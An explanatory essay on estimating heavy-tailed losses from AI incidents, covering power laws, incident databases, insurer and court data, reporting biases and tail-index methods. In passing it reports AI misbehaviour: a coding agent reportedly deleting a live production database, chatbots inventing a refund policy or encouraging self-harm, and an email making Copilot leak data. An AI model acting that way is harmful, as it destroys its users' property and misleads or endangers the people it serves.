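# The tail of AI incident losses and the effect of safety measures on it

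## What is a heavy-tailed loss distribution?

A loss distribution describes how large the losses from some kind of event tend to be, such as what share are below $10,000 or above $1 million. Its upper tail covers the largest losses. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that tail thins out so slowly that a few events can cost more than all the others combined. According to the Actuarial Community's open textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), a few large losses usually account for the greatest part of what insurance companies pay out. It is much less clear whether losses from AI systems follow the same pattern, and Perrier's *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes how little empirical data there is.

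If incidents all cause roughly the same loss, a safety measure that prevents most of them also prevents most of the harm. When the loss distribution is heavy-tailed, a few incidents can account for most of the harm, so the reduction depends on which incidents the measure prevents.

This problem already appears in the public record on AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of incidents involving frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) with an index of its use. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index nearly quadrupled while the usage index rose about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Over roughly the same years, the largest single losses seemed to grow. In 2022 the well-known case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 it was a lawsuit alleging that false claims from Google's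 AI search feature had cost a Minnesota solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

This is weak evidence. The index has three annual data points and mixes real harm with misuse that companies blocked, the cases are hand-picked, and the lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk. Trout and colleagues also concede that their ratio does not measure the distribution of losses. This gap is crucial because if the rate of incidents fell to a fifth while the average loss rose fivefold, harm per unit of use would not change.

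### Incidents, severity and exposure

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm. An event that could plausibly have led to harm is a hazard. A medical chatbot's recommendation of the wrong dose is a hazard if a nurse catches it, and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes definitions that make the same distinction between actual and potential harm. Its list of harms includes injury, damaged property, disrupted infrastructure and violated rights.

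Severity is the size of the harm from one incident, measured in money, deaths, injuries or a rating. Ratings can hide the tail, because a five-point scale might put a $10 million loss and a $10 billion loss in the same top category. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, therefore allows averages only for harms on a ratio scale (currency, hours of outage, people affected), where twice the number means twice the harm.

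Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts incidents, such as tasks, miles or system-years, and frequency is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Ten incidents in a month mean one thing for a system that handled a thousand tasks and another for a system that handled a billion. Srivastava takes a single request, session, transaction or decision as the unit, and splits the expected loss per unit from technical failures into three factors:

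expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given harm

The first two factors give the frequency of incidents, and safeguards that catch a failure in time lower the second. However, the product doesn't distinguish rare, very large losses from more frequent, small ones. A one-in-a-billion chance per transaction of losing $1 billion adds $1 to the expected loss, as does a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100. But the $1 billion loss could bankrupt a firm that can easily absorb losses of $100.

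Telling such cases apart requires the whole distribution. A quantile is the value below which a given share of losses falls, so 1% of losses exceed the 99th percentile. The exceedance probability, P(X > x), is the chance that an incident's loss X is larger than x. The exceedance rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure with a loss larger than x, which equals incident frequency multiplied by exceedance probability.

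Exceedance probability and exceedance rate are easy to confuse, which can lead to wrong conclusions about a safeguard. If a system has 1,000 incidents per million tasks, ten of which cost more than $1 million, and a new safeguard prevents 900 of the smaller ones, the exceedance rate at $1 million is still ten per million tasks. But the exceedance probability rises from 1% to 10%, because only 100 incidents remain. A reader who saw only per-incident figures would think the safeguard had backfired, while one who saw only incident counts would credit it with a 90% improvement.

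### How fast the tail falls

The exponential distribution is the usual benchmark for a tail that is not heavy. Its exceedance probability is

P(X > x) = e^(−x/θ)

where θ is the mean. Each additional $100,000 of loss cuts the probability by the same factor, and a few dozen such cuts make it negligible. A heavy tail is an upper tail that falls off more slowly than any exponential. However large a θ one picks, the heavy tail eventually lies above the exponential curve and stays there.

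The most important heavy tail is the power law, and its simplest version is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α, for x at or above x_min

Here x_min is the smallest loss that the law covers and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling the loss threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, at any size above x_min. With α = 1.25 that factor is about 2.4, so losses above $2 million are about 2.4 times rarer than losses above $1 million, and the same ratio holds between $2 billion and $1 billion.

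In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a normal bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). Its tail falls more slowly than any exponential and faster than any power law, so it is heavy by the definition above. The Actuarial Community's textbook presents a different test that classes the lognormal as light-tailed, but notes that the test more popular among academic actuaries classes it as heavy. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) calls the lognormal one of the strangest things in statistics because it behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when σ is small and like a very heavy-tailed one when σ is large.

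The textbook's test turns on moments. The k-th moment is the average of X^k; the first is the mean, and the second is what one needs for the variance. For a positive loss,

E[X^k] = k ∫ x^(k−1) P(X > x) dx

Under a power law the integrand far out behaves like x^(k−1−α), and the integral is finite only if k is smaller than α. So the mean is infinite when α is 1 or below, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or below. An α of 1.25 leaves a finite mean and no finite variance, which rules out the standard error and most of the familiar machinery built on it. The exponential and the lognormal have finite moments of every order. (Conventions differ here too. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, uses α for the exponent of the density, which is one larger, so his thresholds are 2 and 3.)

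Newman explains that when a distribution has an infinite mean, any finite set of observations still has a finite average, but that average never settles as observations are added, because every so often one is large enough to pull it up. Real losses have a ceiling, since no incident can cost more than everything there is, so their average does eventually settle, though this may happen too late to be useful.

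Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and far tails, describes how heavy a tail is with a shape parameter ξ (xi). For a power-law tail, ξ = 1/α, so a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The mean is infinite when ξ ≥ 1, and the variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2. The exponential distribution has ξ = 0, as does the lognormal in the limit.

Some modellers have begun to include heavy tails in models of AI systems. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) models a warehouse-picking robot's ordinary behaviour with a light-tailed distribution from older, non-AI robots, then adds a small probability ε of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution (ξ > 0). Experts can estimate ε and ξ until data are available. The heavy tail in this model is an assumption about AI rather than an empirical finding.

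### Three distributions with the same median

Suppose the median loss from an AI incident is $100,000. The table summarizes the rest of each distribution. The numbers come from the formulas and do not describe any real system.

| | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Pareto, α = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 75th percentile | $200,000 | $196,000 | $174,000 |
| 90th percentile | $332,000 | $360,000 | $362,000 |
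| 99th percentile | $664,000 | $1.0m | $2.3m |
| 99.9th percentile | $1.0m | $2.2m | $14.4m |
| 99.99th percentile | $1.3m | $4.1m | $91m |
| Mean | $144,000 | $165,000 | $287,000 |
| Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of incidents | 6% | 9% | 40% |

The lognormal and Pareto distributions are similar in the middle. The Pareto loss is smaller at the 75th percentile, and the two are about $2,000 apart at the 90th, so an analyst with a few dozen incidents would struggle to tell which distribution produced them. They differ much more in the tail, where a loss above $10 million happens about once in 630 incidents under the Pareto and about once in 480,000 under the lognormal. Each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the Pareto loss by 6.3 but adds only $332,000 to the exponential loss.

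A safety measure that prevents the smallest 90% of incidents and leaves the worst 10% alone would remove 67% of the expected harm under the exponential distribution, 61% under the lognormal, and only 37% under the Pareto. A measure that prevents 90% of incidents regardless of their size would remove 90% of the expected harm under all three. The two measures would look the same in a chart of incident counts.

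### Why averages mislead

Taleb illustrates heavy tails by comparing height with wealth. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If two randomly chosen people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is one person with nearly all of it and one with about $1,000. Heavy-tailed losses behave like wealth, so a terrible annual total is usually due to one terrible event. This makes them hard to insure, because insurance depends on many modest losses evening out.

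Real data on cyber losses show a heavy tail, though these are not data on AI incidents. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) analysed events from 2008 to 2020 in a commercial loss database. The 668 losses at companies in the information sector had a median of $37,740 and a mean of $12.05 million, and three-quarters of them were at or below about $1 million. The largest was $5 billion, about 62% of the total. Without it, the mean is about $4.6 million. Neither mean is a good estimate of what a cyber incident will cost a typical company in the sector.

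The $5 billion figure calls for some caution. Peters and colleagues note that very large reported amounts may never become realised losses. Across all sectors, their analysis also covers only the 3,792 events with the necessary financial and company details, out of more than 132,000 in the database. The mean for a whole sector can therefore depend on whether a single entry is right.

Before-and-after comparisons are fragile in the same way. *On the concentration of large deviations for fat tailed distributions* (2012) addresses what to conclude when an observed average is far from the theoretical one. With thin tails, it is sensible to conclude that the whole distribution has shifted, but with fat tails, the most likely explanation is that one observation is exceptional and the rest are ordinary. So if average losses fall in the year after a company adopts a safety measure, the measure may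 have worked, or a single large incident may have raised the average the year before.

The average loss in a short record usually underestimates the true mean, because rare events contribute much of that mean and a short record usually contains none of them. According to Taleb, 92% of observations fall below the true mean in the Pareto distribution that corresponds to the "80/20" rule. In the example with α = 1.25, 87% do. Losses above $10 million contribute about 28% of the expected harm in that example, yet a record of 200 incidents has a 73% chance of containing none.

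A history without large losses is therefore poor evidence of safety, and the worst loss so far is a poor guide to the size of the next record loss. Taleb's example is an engineer who builds levees to the height of the worst past flood, forgetting that this flood itself exceeded every flood before it. A loss that breaks the record exceeds it by $144,000 on average under the exponential distribution in the table, but averages five times the old record under the Pareto.

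A longer record may not fix this if people cause the losses on purpose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models two types of attacker on the financial system. Attackers who want money choose peripheral targets, do limited damage, and generate most of the observable history, while those who want destruction attack the shared infrastructure and cause the losses in the tail. In the model, more incidents would not remove the bias in the history, because it comes from what the attackers want. The result is theoretical and depends on the sharp split between the two types, but the worry seems reasonable for any AI system that criminals can use.

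Because the average of the recorded losses is unreliable, Taleb suggests estimating α first and calculating the mean from it. This accounts for losses larger than any on record, provided the estimate of α is good and the power law still holds for those larger losses.

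## What data exist on the severity of AI incidents?

Estimating a tail index requires a list of incidents with the loss from each. The main public collections of AI incidents mostly omit losses. Lawsuits and insurers' files do contain amounts of money, but these are often sums demanded or set aside, which can be far from what the incident cost.

### What the incident databases record

The table lists five public collections. It largely follows a comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), who built the last of the five.

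| Collection | What one entry covers | What it records about severity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident, with links to public reports | Harms, through optional taxonomies |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An incident from the AI Incident Database | A rating in each of 13 categories of harm |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An incident or hazard, from clustered news stories | Labels for harm and severity |
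| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy, from public sources | Harm, alongside risk, sector, system and governance |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability | Whether a real party suffered harm |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers who submit news stories and other public reports. Its harm fields belong to optional taxonomies, so they may be blank. The OECD's monitor counts hazards as well as incidents, so anyone studying losses has to remove the events that harmed nobody. AIAAIC is curated by hand and also covers controversies about algorithms and automation, which may not involve any loss.

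The most extensive work on severity is the MIT tracker, which uses a large language model to rate the harm from incidents in the AIID. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original method. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet first read the reports, summarised the incident and listed the harms. A second call then rated each harm from that structured list alone, because commentary in the news reports had led to misclassifications. The scale had ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which hosts the tracker, now lists 13.

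Mylius calls the rating criteria quantifiable, and one of the tracker's preset filters defines "severe or catastrophic" incidents as those rated 4 or higher. He does not claim that a level means the same amount of harm in different categories. Yet the tracker also lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which groups a 4 for privacy with a 4 for physical harm. A Gini coefficient or Lorenz curve (two ways to measure how concentrated a total is) based on such ratings would show the concentration of rating points, but dollar losses could be far more concentrated.

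The model also makes mistakes. From spot checks, Mylius estimates that its rating may differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and a few ratings were much further off. The MIT AI Risk Repository now claims that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but has not yet published the supporting article. Even that level of error matters at the top of the scale, because far more incidents probably belong just below the top than at it. Suppose 100 incidents deserve a 3 and 20 deserve a 4. If the model gives a tenth of each group the other group's rating, ten incidents move up and two move down, so 28 look severe instead of 20, an overcount of 40%.

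The Agent Incident Registry, from September 2026, covers only AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools and delegated authority. Its 487 records run from 2022 to early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues mark harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, which happened in 184 records (38%). They include a case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live production database, but not a demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody documented any customer loss.

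The registry has a field for bands of financial loss, but Kumar and colleagues left it out of their analysis because too few sources gave the information. Their analysis therefore only distinguishes realised cases from unrealised ones. Each campaign also gets one record however many victims it had, so a realised case with more than 30,000 downloads counts the same as one in which attacker-controlled code ran on 16 people's machines.

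Selection effects in such a catalogue can look like facts about AI. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems involved realised harm, against 8% of those on assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous, because most of the assistant records come from researchers and vendors who disclosed a vulnerability before anyone came to harm, while over half of the fully autonomous records come from attacks and failures in the field. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of disclosure types, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants.

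The registry contains even less information about safety measures. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not mention how the safeguards performed, and news outlets seldom report on safeguards that work. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, say that they cannot tell from their data whether controls are effective.

### What insurers and courts add

Insurers should know more about severity, since they deal in amounts of money. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial, the business insurance arm of the German insurer Allianz, published a report on AI losses. According to IT-Online, the company is already tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. Its examples are accidents allegedly caused by defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits in which shareholders accuse executives of misleading them about AI. Allianz Suisse's German press release, *Gemeldete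 Schäden KI-Schäden spiegeln tatsächliches Risiko nicht wider*, specifies that the millions are a reserve value, meaning money an insurer sets aside for claims it may have to pay.

The report also projects that these cases could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total. The German release is not quite consistent on this point, because its opening paragraph describes AI losses as easily exceeding sums in the hundreds of millions. Current claims data would not put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Allianz's *AI Risk* attributes the gap between the worry and the losses partly to a "grey area" of incidents in which AI probably played a role that nobody can prove, and partly to losses lagging behind adoption. Both explanations are plausible, but they also suit a company that sells insurance, and the claims data alone are not enough to distinguish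 them from the simpler explanation that AI has not yet caused many large losses.

Allianz sorts AI losses into four kinds: those that AI causes directly, those where it is a material factor in a wider business or legal problem, those where it helps an attacker, and those where a firm depends on it so heavily that an unrelated failure lasts longer and costs more. Only some of these losses come from AI incidents as defined here. For example, a shareholder suit over "AI washing", where a company overstates what its AI can do, is about what executives said, and the AI itself may not have harmed anyone. Such suits are among the most visible AI claims Allianz sees. US plaintiffs filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in 2026 up to August, against 16 in all of 2025. Pooling these suits with vehicle crashes and chatbot errors means fitting a single tail to very different events.

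According to Allianz, an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that gets as far as data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one that the victim detects and contains early. This suggests that early containment might greatly reduce the largest losses, at least in cyber incidents. But the attacks that defenders catch early may have been weaker to begin with, so the ratio probably overstates the effect of containment.

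Court records also contain amounts, but largely for different harms. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI incidents, US lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation dominates the incidents, while the lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property, so one can't use court awards to fill in the amounts missing from an incident database.

Even a single lawsuit can produce several amounts, because the sums claimed, awarded, settled on and finally paid can all differ. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false claims in its AI search feature, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the complaint alleges $25 million in lost sales in 2024. The company is therefore claiming more than four times its alleged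 lost sales for that year, and its lost profit would be smaller than those sales.

In the Air Canada case, a judge reached a decision, but it only required the airline to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues, and no court had to establish that loss. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) also mentions major settlements over intellectual property, safety and security. A paid settlement is an actual loss, but its size reflects the cost and risk of a trial as well as the harm.

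Estimates of potential liability don't belong in a loss record. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers who specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover, and PYMNTS notes that some people in the industry regard such warnings as overblown and as marketing for new products.

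### Which way the distortions bend the tail

Small incidents mostly go unreported. A company that refunds a customer after a chatbot error has little reason to tell anyone. The missing incidents make the median recorded loss and the exceedance probability too high, but they don't change the exceedance rate for large losses.

Whether they affect α depends on how reporting changes with size. If a database catches every loss above $1 million, an analyst can fit the tail above $1 million and nothing goes wrong. If the chance of a report keeps rising with the loss, the tail looks heavier than it is. Suppose that chance grows in proportion to x^β. The recorded losses then have a tail index of

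α − β

instead of α, up to the size at which the database catches everything. With a true α of 1.25, a β of 0.25 brings the recorded index down to 1, where the mean is infinite. That takes only a 19% higher chance of a report for each doubling of the loss, which doesn't seem like much.

Large and dramatic incidents get extra attention, which also biases the estimated exceedance rate upward. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English. The rate is also too high if several accounts of one disaster become separate records. Duplicates are common in the raw material, and Kumar and colleagues merged 115 of their 602 candidate records into others. However, the same databases under-represent chronic, diffuse and systemic harms, some of which could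 be very large. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a few applicants at each of several thousand firms might never be recorded as an event, which would make the tail look lighter.

Confidential settlements probably also make the tail look lighter than it is, because defendants facing ruinous claims have the most reason to pay for silence. Sometimes only the amount is secret. The incident then stays in the database without a loss figure, and analysts who drop incomplete records will exclude it.

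Pending suits can bias the estimated tail in either direction, depending on how the analyst counts them. Entering Wolf River's full $110 million claim would make the tail too heavy if the company receives only $5 million. Leaving out every unresolved case would make the tail too light for recent years if larger disputes take longer to resolve. Since most AI litigation is recent, this choice could easily matter more than the choice of statistical method.

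Disputes over whether AI caused a loss can bias estimates of the tail in either direction. Insurers may record AI losses under cyber, product liability or crime. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in "silent" cover, meaning conventional policies that insurers priced without considering AI. The recorded tail will be too heavy if investigators look for AI's role mainly in expensive cases, and too light if they miss its role in large cyberattacks.

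Even when AI clearly played a role, it is also unclear how much of the loss to attribute to it. AI Central presents the Arup fraud as a case with no human decision in the causal chain, but criminals planned it and employees approved the transfer. Some of the £20 million might have been lost to an ordinary scam without AI. Counting all of it as an AI loss overstates the harm from AI by an unknown amount, and such errors matter most for the largest losses.

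Recording one failure as many incidents makes the tail look too light. If a fault in a shared model costs 1,000 companies $1 million each, a single $1 billion loss appears as 1,000 much smaller ones. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but is concerned about a failure that hits many companies at once. RAND identifies five mechanisms through which AI losses could accumulate across lines of insurance. The opposite error is to treat many harms as one incident, which makes the tail look too heavy. This can happen with AIID data because some entries cover hundreds of separate harms.

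Insurance records can also understate large losses. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million, so a loss of $500 million could appear in its files as $50 million. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have each asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from standard corporate liability policies. Future records may therefore omit more losses, since claims that insurers don't cover may never reach their loss data.

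Finally, none of the five collections routinely records exposure. Without it, we cannot calculate exceedance rates, though its absence does not change the distribution of losses given an incident. If losses above $10 million rose from two a year to four, we could not tell from the databases whether AI had become more dangerous or people were using twice as much of it.

The sizes of these distortions are unknown, so there is little reason to assume that those that make the tail look heavier cancel out those that make it look lighter.

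### Estimating harm and exposure from poor data

Legal reporting duties are narrow and don't require publication, so Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that works with public sources. It starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. In their main example, the question is how many conversations per year involve a chatbot encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

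The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two successive periods. The method has four tiers of evidence:

1. The analyst reads the number directly from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings.
2. The analyst combines partial sources and proxy measures. For harm, the count in an incident database serves as a lower bound.
3. Experts give a plausible range, because no public numbers support even a rough estimate.
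4. The analyst abstains, because the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree.

The result seems only as certain as the weaker of the two estimates, since dividing a precise count of harms by a guess at exposure gives an uncertain rate.

Each situation gets one of four labels based on the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. If exposure is growing, the situation is "escalating" when harm per unit rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure is shrinking, the corresponding labels are "concentrating" and "receding". Situations with too much uncertainty are unclassifiable.

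The analyst can test how firm a label is by attaching an uncertainty factor u to each estimate X, so that a 95% interval runs from X/u to uX. The analyst then treats each estimate as lognormal, draws thousands of values at random and counts how often each label comes up. (The lognormal here describes the analyst's uncertainty about a total, not how losses vary between incidents.) With u = 3, the interval spans a factor of nine, and by Mengesha and colleagues' rule of thumb, only a change of about that size supports a meaningful label. There is no formula for choosing u, so the resulting percentages depend on the analyst's judgement.

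Comparing trends cancels out a constant bias. If a database catches 5% of harms in both years, the ratio between the years is still correct. But the comparison can fail badly, as the chatbot example shows. In the AIID, a language model found two full matches for 2024, representing two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. At face value, that is at least a five-thousandfold increase in one year.

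But six of the 12 entries concern individual cases, and three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three are composites, one of which draws on a statement from OpenAI about numbers of its users. Most of the increase therefore probably reflects a company publishing a figure for the first time. Mengesha and colleagues sensibly treat the database count as a lower bound and do not base their argument on it.

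The method counts harms but does not measure how severe they are, which is its main limitation for studying tails. Mengesha and colleagues take a "mitigating" label as a sign that existing safeguards are working. They may be, but harm per use can also fall when a safeguard stops thousands of minor harms and none of the worst ones. One could study the tail by asking the question twice, once for all losses and once for losses above $10 million, and comparing the trends. For most kinds of AI incident, the second question would probably end in abstention.

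### From reports and ratings to risk

Allianz cites the MIT tracker's annual totals as evidence that the risk is growing. The tracker listed 179 incidents for 2023, 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025, a rise of 153% in two years. The German press release describes this as growth in "critical" AI incidents, although the figures appear to be the tracker's totals for incidents of every severity. A study by the insurance economist Martin Eling found that four other databases grew by between 29.7% and 62.2% a year. Eling warns against reading such figures as actuarial loss estimates, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

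The kinds of incident have changed along with the number. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. If the growth consists mostly of scams with modest losses, the exceedance probability at $10 million could fall while the number of losses above that amount stays the same or rises. The annual incident totals are compatible with either a constant or a rising number of these larger losses.

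Ratings could do somewhat better, provided that their levels correspond to amounts. If 100 incidents had a financial loss above $1 million and ten of those had one above $10 million, a power law would imply

α = log(100/10) / log(10) = 1

This estimate of α is crude and depends heavily on the count of ten incidents. If the rater misjudged a few, the true count could be seven, which gives an α of about 1.15 and a finite mean, or 13, which gives an α of about 0.89 and an infinite mean.

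## How is the heaviness of a tail estimated from few incidents?

Two counts, such as the number of losses above $1 million and the number above $10 million, are enough for a crude estimate of the tail index α. An analyst who knows the amount of each loss can get a better estimate by using every loss above some threshold. Suppose a record has five AI incidents with losses above $10 million: $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $40 million and $160 million. These amounts are invented, but a real record could well be this short because so few AI incidents have a verified loss.

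### Why a straight line proves little

The oldest method is to draw a graph. The analyst sorts the losses, works out what share of them are at least as large as each one, and plots these shares against the losses with logarithmic scales on both axes. In the example, the share is 5/5 at $12 million, 4/5 at $15 million, and so on down to 1/5 at $160 million. For a power law,

log P(X > x) = α log x_min − α log x

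so the points should lie close to a straight line with slope −α.

Unfortunately, other distributions can look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots were roughly straight. It's easy to see why this happens with the lognormal. On logarithmic axes, the slope of its density at a loss x is

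−1 − (ln x − μ)/σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. The slope therefore changes by 2.3/σ² with each tenfold increase in the loss. When σ = 1, that is a change of 2.3 and the bend is obvious. When σ = 2, it is less than 0.6, which the scatter in a few dozen points can easily hide.

Even when losses follow a power law, fitting the line by ordinary regression can give a badly wrong slope. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law with a tail index of 1.5. (Like Newman, they report the exponent of the density, which is one larger.) Regression on a histogram gave 0.39 with bins of equal width and 0.19 with bins that widened as the values grew. Either result would wrongly imply an infinite mean, and the standard errors, at 0.05 or less, were far too small to reflect the error. Regression on the exceedance plot gave 1.48 and 1.49, much closer to the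 true value. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* reports a similar experiment and likewise recommends maximum likelihood, which means choosing the α that makes the observed losses most probable.

### The Hill estimator

For a power law, maximum likelihood leads to a simple formula. If losses above a threshold u follow a power law, the logarithm of X/u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, because

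P(ln(X/u) > t) = P(X > u·e^t) = e^(−αt)

So one can estimate 1/α, which is the shape parameter ξ, by averaging the logarithms of the n losses above the threshold. This average is the Hill estimator:

ξ̂ = (1/n) × [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_n/u)], and α̂ = 1/ξ̂

The hats mark estimates. For the five losses, with u = $10 million, the calculation is:

| Loss | Loss divided by threshold | Natural logarithm |
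|---|---|---|
| $12m | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| $15m | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| $20m | 2 | 0.69 |
| $40m | 4 | 1.39 |
| $160m | 16 | 2.77 |
| Average | | 1.09 |

This gives ξ̂ of about 1.09 and α̂ of about 0.92, which implies an infinite mean. The standard error of α̂ is roughly α̂/√n, or 0.41 here, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.7. That formula is unreliable for five losses. An exact calculation, based on the gamma distribution of the sum of the logarithms, gives an interval from 0.3 to 1.9. With either interval, five incidents are too few to determine whether the mean is finite.

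The result also depends heavily on one incident. Without the $160 million loss, α̂ is 1.5 and the mean of losses above the threshold is only $30 million. Forecasts vary even more widely. At α = 0.3, one in four losses above $10 million would exceed $1 billion, while at α = 1.9 about one in 6,300 would.

Clauset and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a reliable estimate needs at least 50 losses. Even with 50, the standard error is 14% of α̂, so an estimate of 1.25 would have an interval from 0.9 to 1.6. Nearly 100 losses above the threshold would be needed for the interval around 1.25 to exclude 1. These figures assume that the losses are independent and follow a power law exactly, and neither assumption is safe for AI incidents that share the same underlying model.

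Whether α is above or below 1 matters because many standard tools need a finite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the example of expected shortfall, which is the average loss in, say, the worst 1% of cases. Banks use it to set capital reserves, but it can be infinite if the mean is, which would make it unusable for that purpose. Pooling risks can also stop reducing the overall risk. Peters and colleagues simulated a portfolio of cyber losses from five industries. A high quantile of the pooled quarterly loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times the weighted average of the same quantile for each industry, depending on how they estimated the correlations between industries. With thinner tails, it would normally be smaller than that average.

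### Peaks over threshold

The Hill estimator has a weakness that is easy to miss. Every logarithm in the average is positive, so ξ̂ is always above zero, and even losses from an exponential distribution would produce a heavy-tailed estimate. The peaks-over-threshold method avoids this by fitting a more flexible distribution to the excesses, meaning the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold. According to a central theorem of extreme value theory, for most common distributions these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough:

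P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β is a scale parameter in dollars. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + β/|ξ|. The power law behind the Hill estimator is the special case in which β = ξu.

In the example, the excesses are $2 million, $5 million, $10 million, $30 million and $150 million. Maximum likelihood gives a ξ̂ of about 0.89 and a β of about $13 million. The corresponding α̂ is 1.12, so the mean is now finite, although the five losses and the threshold have not changed.

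This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of ξ̂ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, compared with ξ/√n for the Hill estimator. For ξ = 0.8 it is more than twice as large, so the same precision requires about five times as many losses. The rough 95% interval for ξ from the five losses runs from −0.8 to 2.5, a range that includes a power law with an infinite mean, an exponential tail and a tail with a hard upper limit.

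When there are few losses, the Hill estimator gives a narrower interval than an estimator that doesn't assume a power law, but only because it makes that assumption, which the researcher may want to test. It seems best to report both estimates.

### Choosing the threshold

Both methods require a threshold. A threshold that is too low biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's pattern, while one that is too high makes the estimate noisy because few losses remain. Raising the threshold in the example from $10 million to $12 million, $15 million and $20 million changes the Hill estimate of α from 0.92 to 0.88, 0.83 and 0.72. With so few losses this drift means little, but an analyst who wanted a heavier tail could get one by choosing a higher threshold that still looked reasonable.

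A common approach is to plot the estimate against the threshold, which is known as a Hill plot, and look for a region where it is stable. Some analysts in finance simply keep the largest tenth of the losses, or the largest √n of them. Clauset and colleagues object that judging a plot by eye is subjective, and instead try each possible threshold in turn:

1. Estimate α from the losses above that threshold.
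2. Find the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the observed one. This gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.
3. Keep the threshold with the smallest distance.

In simulations, this method recovered the true threshold well when about 1,000 or more observations lay above it. No public record of AI losses is nearly that large. Clauset and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by using a distribution that bends only gently into its power-law tail, so easier cases may need fewer observations.

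A standard error that treats the threshold as known is too small, so the final interval should also include the uncertainty about the threshold. To estimate that uncertainty, one can resample the whole record at random with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and choose a new threshold and estimate α again each time. The spread of the α estimates shows how much the result depends on which incidents happened to be in the record.

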